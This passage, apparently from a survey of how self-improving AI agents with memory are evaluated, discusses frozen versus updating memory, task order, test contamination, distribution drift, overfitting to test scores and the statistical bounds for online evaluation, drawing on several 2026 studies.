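Frozen tests also showed larger differences between versions of a memory that had scored similarly during learning. *EvoDisco* removed one component at a time and tried forcing the agent to use a single kind of reorganisation. These seven variants scored between 75.2% and 76.3% on the training tasks, close to the full system's 77.7%. On the held-out tasks with a frozen memory, they scored between 79.3% and 85.7%, against 88.6% for the full system. With only 140 held-out tasks, the ranking of the seven could easily change in another run. But the larger gaps on held-out tasks are a reason not to judge a memory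 only by the agent's score while building it.

### Repairing old failures and solving new problems

Lessons often help an agent with the tasks that produced them but not with others. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects using frozen copies of the same memory.

The researchers first ran each model without a memory and selected tasks that it failed three times. The agent then started with an empty memory, attempted these tasks in sequence, and learned only from further failures. It never saw a verdict or a correct answer. At several checkpoints, the researchers froze the memory and tested the agent once on each held-out task. After each memory update, they also let the agent retry the tasks that had supplied the new lessons, again with the memory frozen.

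The study covered ten models and three kinds of memory: ReasoningBank, SkillOpt and Evo-Harness. SkillOpt revises a single document of instructions and keeps a revision only if it improves results on separate validation tasks. Evo-Harness maintains general strategies along with procedures for particular kinds of task.

The held-out tasks included 134 from ALFWorld, 100 customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench-Verified, 80 from WebShop and 165 from a corrected version of WebArena. In all four environments, the agents fixed some of their earlier failures but rarely made lasting progress on the held-out tasks.

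On the WebArena sites, agents with ReasoningBank succeeded on 3.5% to 15.4% of their retries, depending on the model and the site. Most of these agents finished at or below their original success rate on held-out tasks. For example, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B succeeded on 11.1% of its retries on a Reddit-like forum, but its held-out score fell from 15 of 27 tasks to 13. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, fell from seven to two on the same 27 tasks. Samples this small are weak evidence about any one model, so the finding depends on how often the pattern recurs.

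Even the repairs may overstate what the agents learned. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of completing a task on each attempt. The chance that it fails three preliminary attempts and the first attempt in the sequence is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so many such tasks will qualify for a retry. The agent would then complete about 10% of them on the retry even if its lessons were useless.

One exception to the lack of progress was on WebShop, where SkillOpt raised Qwen3.5-27B's average held-out score from 21.64 to 32.18 out of 100. But with Evo-Harness, the score of OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 31.06 to 23.79. When Zhao and colleagues extended the ALFWorld sequence to 800 tasks, the held-out results still showed no sustained improvement.

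#### Why the lessons did not transfer

One cause was that agents misunderstood their failures. In an ALFWorld task, an agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched all ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there to look for the lamp, and ran out of steps. In the lesson it saved, the agent praised the exhaustive search and recommended using it again.

Three annotators checked lessons like this one against the records of the attempts. For Qwen3.5-27B with ReasoningBank on ALFWorld, 41.3% of the reviewed updates credited something that had contributed to the failure, and 46.5% identified the wrong cause or missed the right one. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol with Evo-Harness were lower, at 21.2% and 31.0%.

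Zhao and colleagues tried keeping only lessons that people had verified as correct, in five combinations of model, memory and benchmark. The agents repaired slightly more of their old failures in all five, but in four the final held-out score was no better than with no memory. Many correct lessons were still too closely tied to the steps and conditions of the original task.

Agents improved more on held-out tasks when they could learn from successful attempts. This comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the successful attempts came from easier tasks that the model had already completed three times. The result fits the large ALFWorld gain in *EvoDisco*, where the agent learned from both successes and failures. The two studies also tested different kinds of transfer. *EvoDisco*'s 140 held-out tasks resembled its training tasks, while Zhao and colleagues tested on 134 tasks from the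 part of ALFWorld labelled "unseen".

A memory can help an agent more with problems it has already seen than with new ones. This is another reason to keep the test problems, and close variants of them, out of the historical split. Otherwise, a memory that only helps with those problems could look like a general improvement.

### The effect of task order

With an updating memory, the same tasks can produce a gain or a loss depending on their order. Ye and colleagues at Salesforce found this when they re-evaluated Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank using GPT-5-mini, with the memory updating throughout the test. They ran each experiment three times, first in the benchmark's default order and then in two random orders.

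To remove one source of error, Ye and colleagues gave the model that wrote the lessons the true verdict on each attempt, not a language model's judgment. The agents could therefore learn from both the test tasks and the official grader. These are average success rates on WebArena's 812 tasks:

| Task order | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 54.8% | 54.1% | 56.3% |
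| First shuffle | 54.8% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| Second shuffle | 54.8% | 49.8% | 50.7% |

The no-memory score appears in every row because that agent treats each task separately, so its expected score doesn't depend on the order.

In the default order, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points, with a p-value of 0.23. If the memory had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur in about 23% of such experiments. After three more runs of each agent, the averages were 54.2% without a memory and 55.6% with ReasoningBank, and the p-value was 0.07, still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

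In the shuffled orders, ReasoningBank scored about 4.5 points below the agent without a memory. This loss is much harder to attribute to noise. The published figures imply that either agent's overall score typically changes by a point or less between runs, if results on the different groups of websites vary independently. The easy tasks at the start of the default order may let the agent collect sound lessons before it reaches the hard tasks.

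The effect of order was not the same everywhere. On VisualWebArena, a set of 910 web tasks that involve images, ReasoningBank did slightly better in the shuffled orders (56.0% and 56.4%) than in the default order (55.6%), and the agent without a memory scored 54.9%. Agent Workflow Memory fell from 54.5% to 52.4% and 52.9%. Ye and colleagues also tried two other models on WebArena, with one shuffled order:

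| Model | No memory | ReasoningBank, default order | ReasoningBank, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.6% | 40.5% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |

With Gemini, a developer would report a two-point gain after trying only the default order, but a one-point loss after trying only the shuffled order. With a frozen snapshot, the expected score would be the same in both orders.

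Leakage did not always inflate the score here either. The agents received lessons from the test tasks, based on correct verdicts, yet on WebArena they often did worse than an agent with no memory. Ye and colleagues did not test a frozen memory, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from continual updating. The same bad lessons might have done as much damage in a frozen snapshot.

### How early luck spreads

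Chance events in one task can affect later tasks, which can also make repeated runs differ more. WebArena includes a map service whose directions page sometimes failed to load. In some runs, the agent then estimated the distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a globe, and guessed the driving time.

Estimating an answer sometimes worked. One task asked whether someone could drive from Pittsburgh's airport to a university within an hour, and the grader checked only that the answer contained "yes". The agent's estimate passed, so it saved estimating as a successful strategy. The earlier in a run it saved this advice, the more often it retrieved it later. The grader's verdict was correct, but it didn't prevent this mistake because the grader hadn't checked how the agent reached its answer.

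Ye and colleagues measured how much scores varied across three runs on 12 groups of tasks from three benchmarks. They compared each of two memory designs with an agent that had no memory, making 24 comparisons. The standard deviation was higher with memory in 17 comparisons, lower in five and the same in two. On 180 tasks from a GitLab site, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank.

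Three runs give only a rough estimate of variability, and the increase depended on the model. For ReasoningBank on WebArena, the standard deviation rose in eight of 12 comparisons with GPT-5-mini, seven of 12 with GPT-OSS-120B and five of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is too early to conclude that updating memories generally make results less stable. But one run is clearly not enough, because even the scores of agents without a memory varied by several points on some sites.

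The researchers gave the lesson-writing model the grading criteria and the browser's error messages, and told it not to recommend actions that the agent could not take. In the first shuffled order, this raised ReasoningBank's score from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the 54.8% of the agent without a memory. The improvement shows that some of the loss came from bad lessons that could have been fixed without freezing the memory.

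### Comparing frozen and updating versions of one agent

A direct test of freezing would start two copies of an agent with the same memory, let only one keep learning, and give both the same problems. Jiang and colleagues come close to this with GenMem. Their evolving and frozen conditions start with the same memory and use the same models, all based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the evolving condition, the agent updates its memory from a stream of questions and is regularly tested on a fixed set of other questions, with memory updates turned off during the tests.

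GenMem gives each memory a permanent address, and a model learns which address to look up. The researchers compared it with three systems that search the text of the memories and rebuild their search index after updates. The table gives accuracy on the fixed questions before the stream began and at the last of nine later checkpoints.

| How the agent finds memories | At the start | At the last checkpoint |
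|---|---|---|
| GenMem's addresses | 30.56% | 36.20% |
| Matching words (TF-IDF) | 30.02% | 31.08% |
| SkillRouter, a trained search model | 28.74% | 28.95% |
| Matching meanings (Qwen3 embeddings) | 28.53% | 27.98% |

A frozen copy of GenMem's initial memory should stay near 30.56% because it never changes. Compared with that baseline, updating the memory added 5.6 points. This gain is legitimate learning as long as the fixed questions do not also appear in the stream, since the agent then improved on questions it had not learned from. The other three systems gained about one point or less, which suggests that new lessons are of little use if the agent can't find them.

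GenMem's accuracy improved unevenly, falling from 32.83% to 31.49% between two checkpoints before rising again. Jiang and colleagues do not claim statistical significance, which would require repeated runs.

These checkpoint scores measure how much the agent improved, not contamination. To measure contamination, researchers would compare the evolving and frozen agents on the stream itself, where the evolving agent can use lessons from one question on the next. Jiang and colleagues' procedure would allow this comparison because they score each answer in the stream before they update the memory.

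*EvoDisco* also reports both kinds of score, but on different tasks. The agents had updating memories on the training tasks and frozen ones on the held-out tasks, so the difference between the scores would reflect both the effect of freezing and any difference in difficulty. A rough correction is to compare each score with the score of the agent without a memory on the same tasks.

| Benchmark | EvoDisco's gain while updating | EvoDisco's gain when frozen |
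|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 21.0 points | 35.7 points |
| WebShop | 0.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Computer administration | 6.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Database | 0.3 points | 2.2 points |

On ALFWorld, the gain was much larger with the frozen memory than with the updating one. The updating score is an average over the whole training sequence, including the early tasks when the memory was nearly empty, while the frozen test used the finished memory throughout. An updating score can therefore underestimate how well the agent performs by the end, as with the invented agent with 20 families of problems, which finished well above its average. The differences on the other benchmarks are too small to interpret.

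Developers could run the missing comparison for CP-Agent by starting both copies from M*, giving both only visible feedback on the 167 test problems, and shuffling the order for each run. If, as assumed earlier, 47 of the problems each have an even chance of being solved, nine runs in each mode would give a standard error of about one point for the difference between the averages. An updating agent would probably vary somewhat more, but a three-point leak should still be detectable. At 3.5 cents per problem, all 18 runs would cost only about $105.

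## What can still mislead when the memory is frozen?

Freezing the memory stops an agent from learning from the target splits, but it doesn't guarantee that they are a good test. The snapshot may already contain the answers, or the test problems may differ in kind from the calibration problems. Developers may use what they learn from test scores to adjust the agent, and the language model's training data may have included the problems. Depending on the fault, the test score, the calibration bound or both will be wrong.

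### Near-copies of test problems in the memory

The historical split can contain a problem that is nearly identical to a test problem, such as the same puzzle with different names and numbers. A lesson from the old version may then solve the new one, even though the developers froze the memory on time. Suppose an agent solves 45% of new problems and 95% of near-copies. If 17 of 167 test problems are near-copies, its expected score is about 50%, five points above its score on new problems.

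CP-Agent solved only four more test problems with its memory than without it, so four test problems that were near-copies of historical ones could account for the whole gain. Wang and colleagues describe how they remove duplicate lessons within the memory but don't describe a search for historical problems that resemble test problems. CP-Agent stores short pieces of advice rather than whole solutions, which lowers the risk, but a sentence that names the right trick can still provide most of the solution to a programming contest problem.

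If only the test problems have near-copies in the memory, the test score is too high but the calibration bound is unaffected. If the calibration problems have them too, the bound is also too optimistic for new problems. This second case is harder to notice because the agent does equally well on both splits, so the two results seem consistent.

As with the families of similar problems earlier, the remedy is to keep everything from one source in the same split. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply this rule in *LabCompiler*, a system that finds and repairs mistakes in laboratory protocols. They made test examples by damaging correct protocols in one of four ways, such as deleting a step or changing a temperature. One protocol could therefore yield several examples, and a memory that included one of them and its correction would reveal the answers to the others. They therefore made the splits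 "protocol-disjoint", so no protocol supplies examples to both the memory and the test set. They built the memory from 400 examples and froze it before testing on 2,000 others.

With the frozen memory, the system identified the type of mistake in 77.6% of the test examples, up from 66.9% without it. On 259 real mistakes by teams in iGEM, a synthetic-biology competition, accuracy rose from 54.4% to 76.8%. The real mistakes came from a different collection of protocols, so near-copies probably don't explain that gain.

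Deciding what counts as one source can be hard. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, describes a mistake in a project to recognise songs in live recordings. Each example was a pair of performances. No pair was in both the training and test data, but a single performance could be in a training pair and in a different test pair. Splitting by file would have been no safer, because one concert may exist as several recordings with different formats and start times. Splitting by song would have put songs from one night on both sides, and a program might then recognise the crowd or the venue instead of the song. Meiklejohn argues that the right unit depends on the claim, so a developer who claims that the program works on new concerts has to keep whole concerts together.

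CP-Agent's dated splits already keep the problems from most contests together, because a contest's problems usually come out at once. But the splits don't account for a 2025 problem that reworks one from 2024.

Developers can also search for overlap directly. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractRL*, did this for a system that repairs faulty tool calls, the structured requests that an agent sends to other software. They compared 426 training records with 64 evaluation records in several ways:

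- **Identifiers:** case numbers and tool names.
- **Content:** fingerprints of the faulty and corrected requests, and groups of requests with equivalent meanings.
- **Structure:** the layout of the data, the location of the fault and the sequence of edits that repairs it.

They found no overlap on any of these measures. The two sets came from different public benchmarks, so matching case numbers would have been surprising. The comparisons of meaning and structure are more informative because they can catch renamed or reformatted copies.

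Programming contests allow another check for copied problems. Developers could run the accepted programs for all 387 historical problems on the tests for all 167 test problems. With one program per historical problem, this would take about 65,000 short runs. If a program written for a historical problem passes a test problem's tests, one problem is almost certainly a copy of the other. But the check would miss a copy with a different input format, and no search can determine how similar two problems must be before a lesson from one gives away the solution to the other.

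Checking the lessons themselves can also help. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model rewrites an agent's instructions and another reviews the changes. The reviewer rejects any addition that copies about ten or more consecutive words from a training case or includes a name found in only one case. It also checks whether a rule would still be correct if every case were replaced. A lesson that fails these checks is probably useful only on a copy of the problem it came from.

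### Problems that change over time

Splitting by date can break the calibration bound's assumption that all the problems come from one source, because contest problems may change from quarter to quarter, which researchers call drift.

A change in problem difficulty alone can change the results. CP-Agent, using DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner, a stronger model than the one behind its main results, solved 89 of the 97 easy test problems, 18 of the 57 medium ones and 1 of the 13 hard ones, or 64.7% overall. If the next quarter had 17 fewer easy problems and 17 more hard ones, the same agent would score about 56%, even if its success rate at each level stayed the same.

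Drift may also help explain why, in the main results with DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat, the full agent scored about 12 points lower on the test problems than at the first calibration step. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. Without the memory, the gap was 4.5 points, which chance could easily produce. This evidence is weak because of the different ways of counting attempts mentioned earlier.

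Drift mainly affects the calibration bound from January to March, which can be wrong as soon as the test begins. The test score remains an accurate count for the problems from April to June 2025, though it may be a poor forecast for later ones.

One remedy is to use dates only to separate the memory from the target problems. CP-Agent's developers could have built the memory from 2024 problems as before, then combined the 333 problems from January to June 2025 and divided them at random between calibration and testing. The two splits would then be exchangeable, and the memory would still be older than every target problem. If problems from the same contest resemble one another, all of a contest's problems should go into the same split, which leaves fewer independent units for calculating a bound. The bound would also apply only to the average mix of problems over those six months, not to problems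 from July.

Developers who expect drift can widen the bound instead. Suppose a clean calibration record gives an upper bound of 4.5% on false admissions, and then a new kind of problem replaces a tenth of the mix. In the worst case, the agent makes a false admission on every new problem, so the bound rises to 14.5%. The wider bound is safe if the developers know how much of the mix will change, but they rarely do. They can easily count hard problems, but a change in style is much harder to measure.

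Reporting results separately for easy, medium and hard problems helps readers adjust for a different mix of difficulty, but it works poorly for small groups. One success in 13 hard problems gives an exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate of 0.2% to 36%.

### Moving a calibrated agent to another benchmark

Moving the calibrated CP-Agent to ICPC-Eval changed the test problems more than moving to a different quarter of LiveCodeBench Pro would. LiveCodeBench Pro draws on Codeforces, a website that runs frequent contests, and on university and school olympiads. ICPC-Eval draws only on 11 recent university contests. It includes 118 of the 139 problems first collected, leaving out those that depended on pictures, required a live exchange with the judge or had no official solution.

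The ICPC-Eval problems are evidently much harder for CP-Agent than the calibration problems. Its first-step success rate was 38 points lower on ICPC-Eval, and differences in counting probably don't explain a gap that large.

The ICPC-Eval score is still a fair result for a fixed agent and useful evidence that the agent works outside its calibration benchmark, but the certificate doesn't transfer to ICPC-Eval. Wang and colleagues observe that each version's certificate is below its ICPC-Eval score, "as required", but their theory requires this only for problems from the calibration source. If the university problems had been even harder, the full agent's score could have fallen below its certificate of 25.4% even with correct calibration.

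The developers could calculate a bound for the new source from the ICPC-Eval results. The full agent solved 40 of the 118 problems within five submissions, which gives an exact 95% interval from about 25% to 43%. This calculation is legitimate because the developers chose the agent before they ran it on those problems. The interval assumes that the problems are independent, which is doubtful because they come from only 11 contests.

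To calibrate first and then test, researchers would have to divide the 118 problems. If they found no false admissions on 59 problems, the upper bound on the false admission rate would be 12.1% at CP-Agent's usual error allowance, compared with 4.5% for 166 problems. They should also check for shared problems, since both benchmarks include university contests and an ICPC-Eval problem could have been in the historical split.

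### Developers who learn from test scores

A developer can carry information from the test to the agent without changing the memory. In the song project, Meiklejohn describes finding that the program confuses two songs, adding a feature to tell them apart, and running the same test again. The program never trained on the test recordings, but the test results still influenced its design. The same thing happens if an AI agent reads the evaluation report and proposes the next version.

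Even a developer who looks only at total scores can be misled, because picking the best test score selects for luck, just as it does on the calibration split. Suppose 20 versions of an agent all have a true success rate of 50%, and the developer tests each on the same 167 problems. Each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/167), or 3.9 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so the best version will appear to solve about 57% of problems, 7 points more than its true rate.

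Real versions succeed and fail on many of the same problems, which makes the best score less inflated. If all 20 versions always solve the same 60 problems, always fail another 60 and have an even chance on each of the remaining 47, the best score will be about 4 points too high on average.

Repeated testing inflates the best score and invalidates any new bound calculated from it. A developer who treats a best score of 95 out of 167 as the only result would calculate a 95% lower bound of 50.2%, just above the true rate. With 20 independent scores, the bound calculated from the best one will be above the true rate about 60% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The original calibration bound still holds for the original agent, but it doesn't cover a version that the developer redesigned after seeing the test results.

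The developer can correct for this by allowing for every version that might have been tested. When each version depends on earlier results, the number of possible versions depends on how much the developer learns each time. After one yes-or-no answer there are two possible next versions, after two answers there are four, and so on. These are the 95% lower bounds for a winning score of 95 out of 167:

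| How the developer used the test | Versions to allow for | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| One version, tested once | 1 | 50% |
| 20 versions listed in advance | 20 | 46% |
| Ten rounds, each answered only "better" or "not better" | 1,023 | 42% |
| Ten rounds, each answered with the exact score | About 10²⁰ | 22% |

The calculation assumes that the answers are the developer's only information about the test problems. It covers the worst case, and the Kaggle competitions described earlier showed little overfitting, which suggests that real inflation is usually much lower. But the worst case is still a reason for people who run a test to reveal as little as possible.

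#### Returning only a pass rate

Wahi's system uses a version of this rule. It split 100 contract-review cases into 81 for training and 19 held out, with similar proportions of passes and failures in each group. The models that diagnosed failures and rewrote the instructions saw only the training cases. The system recorded only the overall pass rate on the held-out cases, not individual failures, and used that rate to warn of overfitting, not as a target.

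After the rewriting, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the held-out cases. Wahi argues that such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence. The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the held-out gain was only two of 19 cases, and the nearest other possible gains were 5.3 and 15.8 points. If two cases improved and none got worse, the data are compatible with improvement on about 1% to 33% of such cases. The gain is probably not random variation between runs, since rerunning an unchanged set of cases typically changed Wahi's results by at most one case.

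Wahi is cautious about the smaller sets, where the held-out split had only four to eight cases, so one case could move the pass rate by 12 to 25 points. The system has no held-out split for sets with fewer than 20 cases.

A held-out split loses its independence if you use its score to decide what to keep. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) tests automatic repairs to an agent that answers questions about long chat histories. The system keeps a repair only if accuracy on held-out questions doesn't fall. This blocked a lot of overfitting. In one run, a gain of 18 points on the questions used to develop the repairs shrank to 4 points on the held-out questions. But a useless repair has at least an even chance of passing such a lenient rule, and in one of the five final runs the system accepted several repairs for a total gain of only one point.

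In the other four runs, held-out accuracy rose by 5 to 10 points. But the held-out questions had also been used to choose which repairs to keep, so they acted as a calibration split, and the gains need confirmation on unused questions. All five runs also drew their splits from the same pool of 500 questions, so their results are not independent. Nakajima proposes requiring a larger gain before accepting a repair and stopping when progress levels off.

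#### The reusable holdout

In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, a more formal way to limit what developers learn. A program compares each version's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the developer learns only that they roughly agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. The threshold is noisy too, which makes it harder to discover by trial and error. After returning a fixed number of these noisy held-out scores, the program gives no more answers.

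For an agent with a frozen memory, the calibration split could replace the training data. The historical split would be a poor choice because the agent already has lessons from those problems. With a threshold of 4 points, if a version scored 55% on calibration and 53% on the test, the developer would see "55%". If a version scored 62% and 51%, the developer would see a figure near 51% and learn that most of the version's apparent advantage was luck.

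The method stays reliable over many more questions than an ordinary held-out split, but it needs a lot of data. Dwork and colleagues demonstrated it with thousands of examples. With about 167 problems in each split and a true success rate of 50%, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 5.5 points. That difference would exceed a 4-point threshold by chance for nearly half of all versions, so the budget would soon run out. The method also offers no protection if a developer opens the test problems and reads the failures.

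For a small benchmark, it is simpler to use each test split once and then find new problems. Meiklejohn calls a held-out set a one-way door because deleting a result, or having another agent rerun the test, doesn't make the data independent again. The data is no longer independent for the version that the result influenced or for that version's descendants. The same recordings can still be used for debugging or for an unrelated question, so Meiklejohn keeps a permanent record of which results each version was exposed to.

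### Problems the model saw in training

Freezing the memory doesn't remove what the language model learned in training. CP-Agent's test problems date from April to June 2025, but the technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2, the model behind its main results, came out in December 2025. The model's training data could therefore include the problems and their published solutions. There is no direct evidence that it does, but the "contamination-controlled" label that Wang and colleagues give both benchmarks doesn't rule it out.

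The GPT-4o results are less exposed to this risk because OpenAI released that model in 2024, although later updates could have included newer data. GPT-4o solved 9 of the 167 test problems alone and 17 as part of CP-Agent. This small gain reflects the whole agent, so it is evidence for tools and memory combined but not for memory alone.

Training contamination can distort both the test score and the bound. If the model saw the calibration and test problems to the same extent during training, the bound may hold for the test score while both overstate performance on new problems. If it saw more of the calibration problems, which have been online longer, the bound can overstate performance even on the test.

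Memorized solutions could lower or raise the memory's measured benefit. A model that has memorized a solution will solve the problem with or without a lesson, which leaves less for the memory to add. But a lesson could also help the model recall a solution that it would otherwise have failed to produce.

Contamination can even get into the snapshot. CP-Agent uses a language model to write its lessons, and a model from late 2025 that summarises a problem from October 2024 may add something it learned from a 2025 problem. The memory would then contain later knowledge even though the historical problems are all dated correctly.

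The usual defence is to test on new problems. For an agent with a memory, these must be newer than both the model's training data and the memory snapshot. Developers have to find new problems for every new model, and a company may update a hosted model without changing its name. Developers also still need to search for near-copies.

When new problems are scarce, developers can plot the success rate by the month each problem was published. A sharp fall after the model's training data end suggests contamination, but the rate would also fall if the later problems were harder. Testing an older model whose training data end before the first problem was published helps to distinguish the two. If its success rate on the same problems stays level, difficulty is a less likely explanation.

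A mistake in a benchmark's answer key can also expose contamination. One of Wahi's contract cases wrongly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Agents that passed this case had found the expected answers in leftover files. A model that reproduces a similar error from a public benchmark has probably seen the answers in training. If it doesn't reproduce the error, it may still have memorised the answers to other cases.

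## How can an agent be tested while it keeps learning?

Developers can test a learning agent by scoring it on each task before it stores anything from that task. The average score then has a statistical guarantee, even though the agent's memory keeps changing. But the average covers every version of the agent during the test, so developers who want to know how good the agent is at one moment also have to test frozen copies on separate tasks.

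The case for such tests is that many agents will keep learning in use. A frozen test gives the same score to an agent that learns quickly and one that never learns, if they start with the same abilities. For the invented agent with 20 families of problems, that score is 50%, which underestimates how well the agent will do in use if users' problems also come in families. A frozen test at the start of the GenMem experiments would not have shown that only one of the four systems would improve much.

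Zhou and colleagues divide self-improving systems into those that finish learning before use, those that learn during use, and those that do both. A frozen test suits an agent that has finished learning. Wang and colleagues designed CP-Agent to learn both before and during use, so their frozen test measures only how it performs at the start of use.

### Scoring each task before learning from it

Online evaluation, as in *Evo-Memory*, repeats the same cycle for every task. The agent searches its memory, combines what it finds with the task, and answers. It receives feedback only after answering, then stores a record of the task, the answer and the feedback. That record can therefore help with later tasks but not with the task it came from.

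The benchmark applies this cycle to ten datasets and more than ten memory designs, two of them new. ExpRAG stores past attempts and retrieves the most similar ones. ReMem also lets the model pause during a task to remove or reorganise memories. The table shows success rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. The ReAct agent alternates between reasoning and acting but keeps no memory between tasks.

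| Environment | Model alone | ReAct | ExpRAG | ReMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 18% | 51% | 74% | 92% |
| BabyAI (instructions in a grid world) | 51% | 57% | 62% | 73% |
| PDDL (planning puzzles) | 17% | 75% | 72% | 83% |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 10% | 44% | 46% | 62% |
| Average | 24% | 57% | 63% | 78% |

ReMem's average was 54 points above that of the model alone, but ReAct gained 33 of those points without a lasting memory, so the remaining 21 are the fairer measure of what learning added. The gains were much smaller on exam questions and other tasks that need only one answer. On these, ReMem averaged 58% with Claude, against 54% for the model alone, and 65% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, against 59%. ReMem's gains tended to be larger on datasets whose tasks resembled one another, which fits earlier evidence that lessons transfer best between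 similar tasks.

The feedback in these experiments was whether the answer was correct, which an agent in use may not find out. Some designs depend heavily on knowing which attempts worked. When the memory included failed attempts as well as successful ones, ExpRAG's success rate on ALFWorld with Gemini fell from 59% in the main experiment to 25%, while ReMem's fell only from 66% to 57%. An online test predicts performance in use better if the agent gets the same feedback in the test as it will get from users.

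### What an online score can guarantee

Suppose the tasks come independently from one source. Let Mᵢ be the agent's memory at the start of task i, and let pᵢ be the probability that an agent with this memory solves a new task from the source. This probability is the agent's ability at that moment and can rise or fall after every task. Let Yᵢ be 1 if the agent solves task i and 0 if it fails.

1. The agent stores lessons only after the score, so Mᵢ contains nothing from task i. Whatever happened earlier, the agent's chance of solving this task is exactly pᵢ.
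2. The difference Yᵢ − pᵢ is the agent's luck on task i. It averages zero, whatever happened earlier. A lucky success may teach the agent something and raise its later ability, but it can't make its later luck better than average.
3. Good and bad luck therefore tend to cancel. Over n tasks, the chance that the average score exceeds the average ability by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²).
4. Setting this chance to 5% gives ε = √(ln(1/0.05)/(2n)). For 167 tasks, this is √(2.996/334) = 0.095, or about 9.5 percentage points.

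The formula in the third step is the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, and its proof is short. Given everything that came before, the luck on each task averages zero and lies in a range of width one, so the average of e^(λ × luck) is at most e^(λ²/8) for any positive λ. Multiplying these bounds over n tasks shows that the average of e^(λ × total luck) is at most e^(nλ²/8). By Markov's inequality, the chance that the total luck reaches nε is then at most e^(nλ²/8 − λnε). Setting λ = 4ε minimizes this bound and gives e^(−2nε²).

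With 95% confidence, the average ability of the successive agents is no more than 9.5 points below the score. The memory can change during the test because this argument adds up luck from agents whose abilities may all differ, whereas the binomial bound for a frozen agent multiplies one unchanging probability by itself. The new bound holds whether the learning rule is good or bad, as long as the agent learns only from tasks that developers have already scored.

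Learning during the test widens the margin of error moderately. If a frozen agent solves 81 of 167 problems (48.5%), the exact binomial method gives a lower bound of about 42% on its ability. If an agent solves 81 while learning, the lower bound on its average ability is 39%.

If a learning agent makes no false admissions on 166 problems, the upper bound on its average false-admission rate is 4.5% at CP-Agent's error allowance, the same as for a frozen agent. The bounds match because the product of 166 chances of avoiding a false admission is never larger than their average raised to the 166th power.

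Scoring first and learning afterwards is a much older practice than language models. A. P. Dawid published work on prequential evaluation in 1984, and Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and John Langford published work on progressive validation in 1999.

The guarantee requires tasks to arrive in an order that doesn't favour the agent. *Evo-Memory* describes sequences in which earlier tasks provide information or strategies for later ones, so its tasks are not independent draws. The calculation still works if pᵢ means the agent's chance of success on the next task in that sequence. But the result then applies only to that sequence, and may not predict how well the agent will do for users whose tasks arrive in a different order.

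### What the average leaves out

The average score can be accurate and still be almost useless for judging the final agent. Suppose an agent solves 60% of its first 160 tasks, then saves a lesson so harmful that it fails the last seven and every task after that. It will score about 57%, which is close to the average ability of its successive versions, even though the final version can't solve anything.

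The same is true of false admissions. The earlier invented agent that saved the lesson "if the public tests pass, stop checking" has an average rate of 0.7% over 166 problems. An upper bound of 4.5% is therefore correct for the average, but that bound is less than a quarter of the final agent's 20% rate.

Updating can make an agent worse, so developers can't assume that the final agent is at least as good as the average. They could save all 167 snapshots and pick one at random for each new problem, which would make the expected success rate equal to the average ability. But users would then often get an agent from before it had learned much.

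An online score is also weak evidence of how the agent would do if it learned again from scratch. GPT-4o scored 99 out of 100 on the Game of 24. If the puzzles were independent draws, the guarantee implies that its average ability during that run was at least about 87%. But the guarantee's margin doesn't include the variation between runs discussed earlier.

*EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups 884 tasks into 120 contexts, each with its own background material, instead of repeating one long sequence from an empty memory. The agent learns from one task to the next within a context, and the researchers reset its memory before the next context. If the contexts are independent, each one is a separate trial of learning, and the variation among the 120 results gives a valid margin of error. The drawback is that each trial is short, averaging about seven tasks.

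### Testing frozen copies along the way

The checkpoint method keeps the online score and periodically tests a read-only copy of the memory on held-out tasks, as in the GenMem and trading-market experiments. Each checkpoint is an ordinary frozen evaluation, so a binomial bound applies to it if the held-out tasks are independent draws.

In *Is One Score Enough?*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method and showed how misleading an online gain can be. They compared several memory designs with an agent that had no memory. One design, G-Memory, organises past attempts and general insights in a graph. The table shows its gain over the agent without memory when both used Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

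| Benchmark | Gain on the stream | Gain on held-out tasks, final memory | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| APIBench (choosing software interfaces) | 16.3 points | −0.3 points | 120 |
| ALFWorld | 10.0 points | −4.2 points | 24 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 5.0 points | 1.1 points | 280 |
| MMLU-Pro physics | 3.3 points | −0.8 points | 129 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.5 points | 0.0 points | 32 |
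| MMLU-Pro engineering | 1.2 points | 7.3 points | 96 |

On APIBench, G-Memory raised accuracy on the stream from 64.5% to 80.8%, but accuracy on held-out tasks was 67.5% with memory and 67.8% without it. With a sample of 120 tasks, a gain of a few points could easily go undetected, but a gain of 16 points probably would not. Lessons that help only with tasks very similar to earlier ones would produce this pattern. On Engineering, the gain was much larger on held-out questions than on the stream, so an online score can also underestimate learning. The ALFWorld loss was one task out of 24, which means little by itself.

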